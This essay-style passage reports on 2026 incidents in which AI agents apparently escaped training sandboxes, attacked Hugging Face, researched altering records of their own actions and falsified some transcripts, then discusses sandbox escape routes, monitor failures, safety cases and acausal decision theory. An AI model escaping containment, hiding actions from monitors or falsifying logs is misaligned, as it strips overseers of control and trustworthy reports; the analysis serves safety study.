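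OpenAI's other known cases all dated from before 20 July, when it found and shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. But on 20 September, a month after the company had announced stronger sandboxes, an agent in training got online through a mistake in the network settings. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*).

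The harm was trivial, but OpenAI's response was slow. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but it took about two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

Pigliucci's advice to unplug a dangerous AI assumes that people can do so quickly. In September, OpenAI's staff had noticed the escape and had every reason to end it, but the company had no quick and reliable way to do so. It has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

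### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI paused training after both escapes. In late July it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The delay was also due to concern about the hacking abilities of Astra, its next model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company expanded its automatic monitoring of how models use tools, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The September pause covered training and evaluation of the most capable models and lasted 11 days, and OpenAI abandoned the model that had escaped.

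On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed them as one way for AI developers to justify building or releasing a system. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

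The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* gives the main recommendations:

- Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting the scoring, and should track how often models recognise that they are being tested.
- They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model in training, and close the gaps they find.
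- They should monitor agents live, keep records that nobody can alter, and have serious alerts pause the run automatically.

Suppose a safety case claims that no agent can reach the internet during a run. As evidence, the developers might show that copies of the model spent a week trying to escape the sandbox, with plenty of computing power, and failed. If a copy escapes, the developers have to repair the sandbox and repeat the test before they can rely on the claim. The strength of the evidence depends on how capable the attacking models are, so a test with last year's model would be little evidence that the sandbox can contain this year's.

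OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each case, any of whom can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This resembles the safer version of the AI-box game, in which every guard has to agree before the box opens. But the managers all work for the company that wants the model, and may share its optimism. The guidelines also do not cover the use of a model after training, by staff or customers.

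thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, they would put OpenAI miles ahead of current practice. He also welcomed a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and said three weeks later that its frontier models now train without live internet access. It had built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web in which agents can practise searching and using applications. This greatly reduces one drawback of isolation, because a model can learn to browse without visiting a real website.

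OpenAI's offline environment is a little like Chalmers's simulated worlds, but its copy of the web is full of the information about people that he wanted to keep out. The environment protects other companies' computers from the model but doesn't make the model less able to persuade people.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its training environment, and it used their findings to strengthen the defences before restarting. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors. They did find previously unknown flaws, including ways out of the virtual machines meant to separate them from the underlying computers. The company had kept a few connected services for jobs such as logging, and in almost all of them the agents found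 weaknesses that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's claim can still be true, because a monitor might have caught an agent that tried to use these routes. But the claim covers only routes that were easy to exploit, so a more persistent model might still reach the internet undetected.

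Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks earlier, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. In the same report, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warns that completely disconnecting AI data centres from outside networks would be costly. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI plans to continue offline training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained how good they would need to be.

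Companies may find it hard to keep accepting these burdens while their rivals do not. Chalmers had worried that competition would push developers to ignore constraints, and by December OpenAI was making a similar point. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set level of ability. The standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce them, and without enforcement a company under pressure could abandon them.

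### Whether the escapes vindicate the doubters

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called the attack on Hugging Face "exactly what has been predicted". Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her alarm carries some weight because she had studied the agents' reasoning closely, but the percentage is an impression, and no scale exists for measuring how close an incident comes to a takeover.

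Some security specialists drew a more modest conclusion. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that the sandbox had been insufficient and that such a test should be run on machines with no internet connection. Colin Shea-Blymyer, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting risky hacking, to measure their full ability. Containment therefore depended more on the sandbox.

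The July attack is little evidence about whether a strong sandbox can hold agents that are good at hacking. The sandbox they escaped from was weak, and they would probably have escaped from it whether or not a strong one could hold them.

But blaming bad construction can become too easy an excuse. If a good box is by definition one that holds, no escape could ever count against boxing. Collins described the same circularity for gravitational-wave detectors. Franklin's solution was to calibrate the instrument independently, and developers can do something similar by describing in advance what a careful box consists of, then having capable attackers test it.

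By that standard, the September escape is better evidence than the July attack. OpenAI had announced stricter isolation, accepted costly delays to achieve it, and knew that outsiders were watching, yet a mistake in its settings still let an agent out. Organisations make such mistakes when they build boxes, so a realistic estimate of how well boxing works has to include them. The attacks that OpenAI staged on its own defences during the September pause are better evidence still, because the attackers were strong and the company was looking for failures. The environment had many flaws, but the agents apparently found no easy way to exploit them unobserved. However, OpenAI is the only source for this and had a strong interest in showing that it could safely resume training.

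The number of attempts matters too. Assume that each agent has only one chance in 100,000 of finding a way out by itself. In a test with 30,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99999^30,000 ≈ 0.26.

After ten such tests it is about 0.95. In July the agents could also share what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. A sandbox that looks almost perfect in a single trial may therefore be unreliable at the scale at which companies now train and test.

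More capable models will probably find more flaws in their containment. GSMinfo's *ШІ вийшов з-під контролю* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, asked what to expect from much stronger systems if people cannot contain present ones. An unnamed OpenAI employee said that models had escaped sandboxes before, and that the company kept patching holes but could never patch everything a creative AI might think of.

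Stronger models can also help defenders, and Brockman said they had made OpenAI far more secure than its staff could have alone. Defenders can attack their own system first and fix the holes they find, but an escaping agent needs to find only one that they missed. It is unclear which side gains more as models improve.

The agents of 2026 were not superintelligent, so their escapes do not test Chalmers's claim that a superintelligence determined to escape would almost certainly succeed. They escaped by finding flaws in software, which did not require them to be much cleverer than people, and not by persuading a keeper, as in Yudkowsky's role-plays. The early debate may have paid too much attention to the arguments a brilliant AI could make to its keepers and too little to ordinary security flaws in the systems meant to contain it.

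The escapes support the modest claim that a sandbox may not be enough by itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI is not an entirely neutral judge, since a company may prefer to blame the limits of sandboxes in general rather than flaws in its own. It now combines several kinds of protection, relying mostly on isolation and monitoring during training and more on alignment once a model has wider access.

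Combining protections helps most when they fail independently. Suppose a sandbox lets one run in 1,000 escape, and a monitor misses one escape in 20. If the failures are unrelated, one run in 20,000 escapes unnoticed. But an agent that can break a sandbox may also be unusually good at deceiving the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the figure rises to one in 2,000. The METR investigation gives some reason to worry about this. In July, agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

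Imperfect isolation is still worth having. A sandbox can stop many escape attempts and delay others, which gives a monitor more time to notice an agent that must break through several barriers. The escapes strengthen the case for better isolation during training, where OpenAI depends on it most.

The dispute over boxing, or isolating AI systems from the outside world, ended because companies put chatbots online, which was not a good reason to end it. Customers wanted online chatbots, so companies would have released them whether or not boxing worked. Their spread supported the forecast that developers would not keep finished products boxed, but it was almost no evidence about whether boxing worked. People mistakenly thought it settled whether isolation still mattered, even though every one of those products had first been a model in a laboratory, where it could still be isolated.

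Nobody has shown that the sandboxes of 2026 were weaker because people had stopped debating containment, and haste or ordinary error could explain their faults. But if people had debated containment more, they would probably have asked who could stop a runaway agent and how long that would take, which OpenAI found out only when it had to stop one.

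## Acausal decision theory and its claimed importance for alignment

A decision theory is a rule for turning beliefs and goals into a choice. Early arguments about AI risk often assumed a machine that picks the action with the highest expected utility. To do that, the machine has to estimate how likely each outcome is given each action, and philosophers disagree about which links between an action and an outcome should count. The rival theories recommend the same action in nearly all everyday choices, but different actions when the outcome depends on somebody's prediction of the choice or on what a copy of the chooser does. People rarely face such cases, but AIs might face them often, since anyone who has a program can copy it or run it in advance to see what it will do.

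### Newcomb's problem

The argument began with a case from the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted hers. It put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both.

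In evidential decision theory, the best action is the one that the player would be most pleased to learn she had taken. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, and treat dollars as utility. If she takes one box, the predictor probably foresaw it, and the box is full with probability p. If she takes both, it is full only if the predictor made a mistake. The expected values are

one box: p × 1,000,000

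both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

If p is the probability that the predictor is right, taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

Causal decision theory also uses expected utility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that it takes the link between an option and its outcomes to be causal rather than merely evidential. The predictor has finished its work, so nothing the player does now can fill or empty the box. Let q be the probability that the closed box is full. The values are then

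one box: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of q, and the predictor's accuracy does not enter the calculation. Causal theorists know that people who reason this way usually leave with only $1,000. They reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, but that the reward does not make their choice rational.

Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer to Newcomb's problem was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. According to the encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem*, professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0 per cent choosing both boxes and 31.2 per cent choosing one.

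The same question arises when an agent faces an exact copy of herself instead of a mysterious predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which the players are psychological twins in separate rooms who know that they reason identically. Both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal theorist defects because her choice can't affect her twin's. Her twin does the same, so they get $1,000 each. An evidential theorist cooperates because her cooperation is excellent evidence that her twin is cooperating too.

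### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would take one box without treating every correlation as a reason to act. He outlined timeless decision theory in 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and published a long paper on it in 2010. He summarized it as choosing as though you control the logical output of an abstract computation. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a twin, or a predictor with an accurate model of the player, is in effect computing the same decision as the player. Someone who follows the theory considers what would happen if that computation had each possible result everywhere it runs.

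Wei Dai, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong, published a related idea in 2009 that became known as updateless decision theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asked readers to imagine being the decision-making code of an AI, which receives an input and must return an output. He treated the physical universe as a program that runs this code in one or more places. The AI looks for every place where the universe runs its code on the current input, works out what would follow from each possible output, and returns the output with the best results overall.

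The difference between Dai's theory and the others shows in a case called counterfactual mugging. An AI has $100. A predictor tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. Paying now brings the AI nothing, so causal, evidential and timeless theory all recommend keeping the money. Dai's AI does not start by ruling out the world in which the coin landed tails. If the predictor is perfect, the average final balances are

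pay on heads: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050

refuse on heads: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = $100,

and it pays. This looks foolish to anyone who has just seen heads. But a programmer who had to write the AI's code before the toss would want it to pay, and that is roughly the position of people who design an AI.

Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a revised version that chooses a complete plan, or an output for every possible input, before looking at the input it has received. The expected utility of a plan f is

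EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E stands for each way the world could go, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the AI follows the plan, and U(E) is its utility. The change matters when copies have to do different things. Suppose two copies of an AI wake in rooms marked 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. A complete plan can say "red in room 1, green in room 2", whereas a copy that considers only its own room has no reason to prefer either button. Nobody could run this procedure as written. With 100 possible inputs and two possible outputs, it would have to compare 2^100 plans, or about 10^30.

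Dai named two open problems. The AI would need a way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts it had not yet worked out, such as what a given program will do. It would also need a way to faithfully translate people's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, which is a harder form of the specification problem.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory as a single rule that could compete with the two standard theories. They wrote all three in the same notation. V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and E(V | ...) is the expected value given whatever follows the bar. Each theory picks the action a that makes one of these quantities as large as possible:

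evidential: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

causal: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The evidential formula uses ordinary conditional probability, so conditioning on an action updates everything correlated with it. The "do" in the causal formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the action directly in a model of the world, then updating only what the action causes. In Newcomb's problem, this leaves the contents of the box unchanged.

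The functional formula applies the same operation to FDT(P, G, x), an entry in the agent's own model that stands for the result of its decision procedure. P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a map of both causal and logical dependencies. When the agent imagines this result changing, its own action changes too, and so does any accurate prediction of that action. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the agent therefore compares an expected $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, as an evidential theorist does. It takes one box, without believing that its choice sends any signal into the past.

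Functional and evidential decision theory disagree about correlations that involve no prediction or copy of the decision. In the traditional example, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual account, an evidential theorist gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares thought this example badly confused, since it requires people not to know their own desires, and they preferred a case called XOR blackmail.

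A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is clean and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will refuse. The letter explains all this. Once she has it, paying would prove that the house is clean, and refusing would prove that it has termites. The evidential theorist therefore pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000.

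Her payment does nothing about the termites. Suppose that 5 per cent of houses have them. A homeowner who always pays gets the letter only when her house is clean, and one who always refuses gets it only when her house is infested. Their average losses are

pays: 0.05 × 1,000,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $50,950

refuses: 0.05 × 1,000,000 = $50,000.

A functional decision theorist refuses to pay because the decision affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites. A causal decision theorist also refuses, because paying has no causal effect on the house.

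In other cases, functional theorists act differently from both causal and evidential theorists. In one, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. Once it is running, causal and evidential theorists pay, which makes them good targets, while a functional theorist refuses. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009, refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, compared with $1,000 for someone who always pays. Refusing is the better plan whenever the error rate is below one in a thousand.

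In another case, a driver finds a stranger dying in the desert and will take him to a city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She judges this with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, the stranger gains nothing by paying, so neither standard theory recommends it. If dying is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, a man who would pay loses an average of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990, compared with 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 for a man who would not.

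| Case | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Stranger in the desert | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly on the grounds that people who follow it tend to end up richer in these cases. But under the theory, a victim should refuse even after the blackmailer has made a mistake and started the program, when refusing will certainly cost her a million dollars. In a 2018 post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejected the assumption that faring better makes a choice rational.

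Using functional decision theory also requires asking what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different result. A procedure with a given input has only one possible result, so this is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,000. Answering such questions requires a map of logical dependence. Researchers have methods for finding out what causes what, but no comparable method for drawing this map. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

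Experiments can't settle which decision theory is right. If people played Newcomb's problem a thousand times, those who took one box would get rich, but causal theorists already predict this. They and their opponents disagree about what each player would have got by choosing differently, which nobody observes. Yudkowsky called evidential and causal theory "eternally unfalsifiable" and said the same of his own theory, in a passage that Oesterheld quotes in a 2017 paper on cooperation between distant civilisations.

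### Trade and cooperation without contact

If a choice can be worth making because of something it doesn't cause, then two parties that can never communicate might still cooperate. The best-known form of this idea is acausal trade. Suppose two AIs are in galaxies too far apart to exchange signals. One wants gardens but lives among barren rocks that are ideal for building computers. The other wants computers but lives on fertile planets. If each can predict the other well enough, each can adopt the rule of helping if and only if the other would help, and both then get more of what they want.

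This arrangement needs strong assumptions. Each AI has to know that the other probably exists, what it wants, and enough about how it works to predict whether it would keep its side of the deal. Each also has to predict the other's prediction of itself, which could lead to an endless loop. Mathematicians have shown that programs that can read each other's code can sometimes escape this loop and cooperate. This would be much harder for an AI that had to guess the code of an AI in another galaxy.

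Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed a form of cooperation that does without detailed predictions and might apply to people today. He called it multiverse-wide superrationality, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* uses its later name, evidential cooperation in large worlds. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When people reason alike, one person's choice is evidence of what the others choose, and it is rational to act on that evidence.
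2. The universe is so large that it contains a vast number of other intelligent beings, most of whom we can never affect.
3. Some of them reason about this argument much as we do, but have different goals.
4. They care about what happens here, and we can sometimes guess what they want and provide it at little cost to ourselves.
5. If we do so, that is evidence that similar beings elsewhere are doing the same for our goals, which leaves everyone better off.

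Oesterheld illustrates the first step with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose in private between giving every other player $2 and keeping $5 for themselves. If they all keep the money, they get $5 each, and if they all give, they get 19 × $2 = $38 each. The correlation need not be perfect. Suppose one player's decision to give raises the probability that each of the others gives by d. She expects to gain $38 × d and forgoes $5, so giving has the higher expected payoff when d is more than about 0.13. Causal theorists reject this calculation because her decision doesn't cause anyone else to give. When Hofstadter tried a similar game on his friends, the early replies strongly favoured defecting, the equivalent of keeping the money. Some of those who cooperated did so for reasons other than the correlation, such as not wanting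 to appear in print as a defector.

The assumption about the size of the universe is the least strange. Space may well be infinite, and in 2003 the cosmologist Max Tegmark called that the simplest and most popular model. Some versions of quantum mechanics also imply many unseen worlds. The assumptions about values are harder to accept. Oesterheld imagines a distant species that cares only about its own members, so nothing anyone does on Earth could benefit it. He also describes two rulers in separate universes, one who wants paperclips and one who wants staples. Each has a fixed supply of steel that is equally good for making either, so neither gains from a deal. He thinks such cases are rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others.

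He also works out when helping is worthwhile in a simple model. Suppose n beings make perfectly correlated choices. Each can either gain b for its own goals or give B to each of k others chosen at random. If all of them help, a given being can expect n chances of k/n to receive B, or kB in total. Helping is better when

k × B > b.

Someone who cares only about suffering, and has already removed nearly all of it within her reach, might have to choose between reducing it by 1 more unit and doing 100 units of good by the standards of distant beings who value art and science. Under the formula, she should clearly help those beings.

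The result depends on perfect correlation. If her choice raises each other being's probability of helping by only d, the gain falls to d × k × B. The number of beings still cancels out, so in this model a vast universe doesn't increase the gain from a weak correlation, though it makes it nearly certain that somebody out there reasons as she does. With k = 1 and the numbers above, helping is worthwhile only if d is more than 0.01. Wrong guesses about what distant beings want reduce the gain further. Nobody has a good way to measure d or the accuracy of those guesses, so the argument shows only that this kind of cooperation could be worthwhile.

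### Why alignment researchers cared

People gave several independent reasons for thinking that acausal decision theory mattered to alignment. For example, someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem might still worry about AIs that would take only one.

The most direct reason for thinking that decision theory matters to alignment is that a designed agent needs a correct decision procedure. This assumes that designers choose the procedure, that a bad one would lead to large losses in situations the agent will actually face, and that the agent would not correct the fault itself. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of such a loss. A man knows that Death has perfectly predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will come for him there. For $1, he can buy a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a 50 per cent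 chance of survival. A causal decision theorist declines the coin because he treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, and so calculates as if he already had at least that chance without it.

The weakest of these assumptions used to be that the agent would not correct itself. MIRI initially imagined an AI that rewrites its own code, and one might expect such an AI to replace a rule that kept losing it money. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an agent using causal decision theory would partly correct itself if given the chance. It would adopt a better rule for future predictions but still take both boxes whenever the predictor had studied it before the change. This is a good reply, but the problem that remains is much smaller than an AI that makes the same mistake forever.

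Deep learning then weakened the assumption that designers choose the decision procedure. Oesterheld had already noted that an AI's decision theory might result from choices about its architecture instead of being written into its code. He thought research on getting it right might be among the most effective ways to do good. But developers of a trained model would have to find out which decision theory it follows, if it consistently follows any, before they could correct it.

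Another reason is that advanced AIs may reason this way about one another, whatever people think of the theories. The blackmail cases suggest that an AI known to give in to threats encourages others to threaten it, and two AIs that can verify each other's code could cooperate where people would have to rely on contracts. This argument assumes that AIs will be able to predict each other well and will act on those predictions, and that decisions people make now will affect how these interactions turn out.

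Good prediction is the most doubtful of these. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagines two people who each design an AI for a contest that ends in a single prisoner's dilemma, with each AI's code hidden from the other. If the designers would defect in such a game, they should apparently build AIs that defect, however sophisticated the AIs' decision theory is. Refusing to pay also deters only blackmailers who first check whether their target would pay. An AI could bind itself to start a war unless its rivals surrendered nearly everything, and carry out the threat regardless of how they reasoned. Prediction is much easier between copies of one model, which are about as close to psychological twins as anything that exists. Companies already run thousands of such copies at once, and the argument is stronger for them than for rival AIs from different developers.

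Some researchers cared more about a confusion they thought the dilemmas exposed than about the dilemmas themselves. Textbook decision theory treats the agent as if it stood outside the world and could freely set its action to any value. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, and may know a lot about its own code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that it will take the $1. If the agent uses evidential decision theory, it can't evaluate taking the $100, because a conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero.

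Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do doesn't help. Suppose the agent believes that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disrupted its brain, in which case it would need a medical check costing $1,000. Taking the $100 then looks like a loss of $900, so it takes the $1, and its belief about itself stays true. An AI with a faulty way of reasoning about its own actions could get stuck like this in much less artificial situations.

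The argument from confusion assumes that real agents are embedded in the world, that existing theory describes them badly, and that people need a better theory to build safe ones. The first two assumptions are hard to deny, but the third is weaker, since people constantly manage to reason about what would happen if they chose differently, without any theory of logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares use this fact to argue that the problem is not hopeless, but it also suggests that a machine could manage with rough habits of thought too.

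In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai gave several purposes for this research, including progress on philosophical puzzles and firmer foundations for human rationality. One reader replied that most of these purposes also applied to many other kinds of research, and that AI safety had recognised open problems that were just as philosophical and more directly useful to solve. Given this objection, supporters need to explain why decision theory should come first, though the objection does not show that the work was useless.

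The last reason is that acausal trade might affect how a misaligned AI treats people. Leaving humanity alive in a small part of the solar system would use very little of a superintelligence's resources. If a distant civilisation cared about beings like us and would advance the AI's goals in return, the AI might spare us without caring about us. This requires an AI that takes such deals seriously, a civilisation willing to make them, and enough help in return to justify the resources the AI gives up. Suppose sparing humanity uses a millionth of the AI's resources, and the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will get the help. The help then has to be worth more than 0.000001 / 0.01, or one ten-thousandth, of everything the AI has.

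That fraction is small, but someone would still have to give it up. A civilisation with spare resources could use them for many other things, and it is unclear why it would choose humanity. An AI might also keep its side of the bargain in ways that people would hate, such as by scanning their brains, killing them, and storing the scans in case someone wanted to buy them.

Bostrom had suggested in 2014 that if humanity built an AI able to make such bargains, other civilisations might be more likely to build one too. Oesterheld took up the idea and considered whether it would make the choice of an AI's values unimportant, since cooperating AIs would all serve the same compromise. He tentatively concluded that it would not. If a thousand equally powerful civilisations joined such a compromise, each would control a thousandth of the goals of a thousand AIs, which is as much influence as complete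 control of one. A civilisation that failed to give its AI the right values would lose that share and have to hope that another civilisation in the bargain wanted the same things.

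## How decision theory lost its place in alignment research

Timeless and functional decision theory both came out of MIRI, but MIRI has had no team working on such questions since the end of June 2024. The work may have stopped because critics refuted the theories, because researchers solved the problem, because the theories stopped mattering once developers trained AI systems instead of designing them, or because the people who cared ran out of time, money or interest. Several of these could be true at once, but only a refutation or a solution would have answered the original questions.

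### What MIRI said about its research

Decision theory was part of MIRI's agent foundations programme, set out in 2014, which aimed to describe agents that are part of the world they reason about. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, said the point was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. MIRI did not expect the answers to tell anyone how to build a safe AI. Soares gave the example that in 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, whereas a student today can learn concepts that remove the confusion. He listed timeless, updateless and functional decision theory among the conceptual advances MIRI had contributed to.

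Soares was mainly announcing a second programme. MIRI had begun it in 2017 and kept its technical details private. The researchers wanted to replace gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights during training. Soares thought a general AI built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align. Agent foundations remained a major focus, and he warned engineers that if functional decision theory didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either.

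The second programme failed. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, but part of the reason was that they were moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. MIRI was still interested in decision theory, though. The same update recommended new theoretical work on agency, and in it the researcher Abram Demski highlighted his own argument that causal decision theorists can be led into bets that lose them money, calling it "a large-ish decision theory result".

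The larger change came after ChatGPT. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon said MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast was that general AI was nine years away. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated both reasons and added that an international agreement would have to hold back frontier AI for a very long time.

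In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team was leaving. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding before deciding to part ways. In the announcement, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work", and in the discussion below it Bensinger said he was glad on balance that such research existed. MIRI's reasons for the split concerned how much time was left and how best to use it, and it did not say that functional decision theory was wrong.

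### Whether the critics refuted it

Two philosophers published detailed criticisms of functional decision theory while MIRI was still promoting it. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main technical objection is that an agent that imagines its decision procedure giving a different result is supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. For example, functional decision theory recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. The supposition that it recommends taking both therefore implies that the closed box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars.

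Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted they had no account of such suppositions. Schwarz added that nobody else had a good one either, and that an agent making them would probably end up with beliefs that break the laws of probability. He asked why they needed to suppose something false. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", an ordinary claim that might be true or false.

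Defenders replied that every theory has this problem. A program with access to its own code can work out what it will do, so when it considers any other action, it is also supposing something impossible. A later critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, answers that causal decision theory doesn't hold the initial conditions fixed, so a causal theorist never has to imagine that the past determined one act and that she performed another. This seems right for people, but it helps less with a program that has access to its exact code, because different initial conditions may mean a different program.

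Schwarz also doubted that functional decision theorists end up better off. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory advised against children, the man might not exist, so it tells him to have them. Say that a miserable life is worth 20, a happy childless one 100 and never existing 0. If the link to his father is strong enough that advice against children would have prevented his birth with probability 0.9, the two policies are worth

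have children: 20

don't: 0.1 × 100 = 10.

A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* accepted this result and held that agents who do well overall would procreate. Schwarz would say that the man already exists, and that anyone who exists in this case is better off childless. Both sides do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether to judge a choice by the options a person now has or by how people with the same policy do on average.

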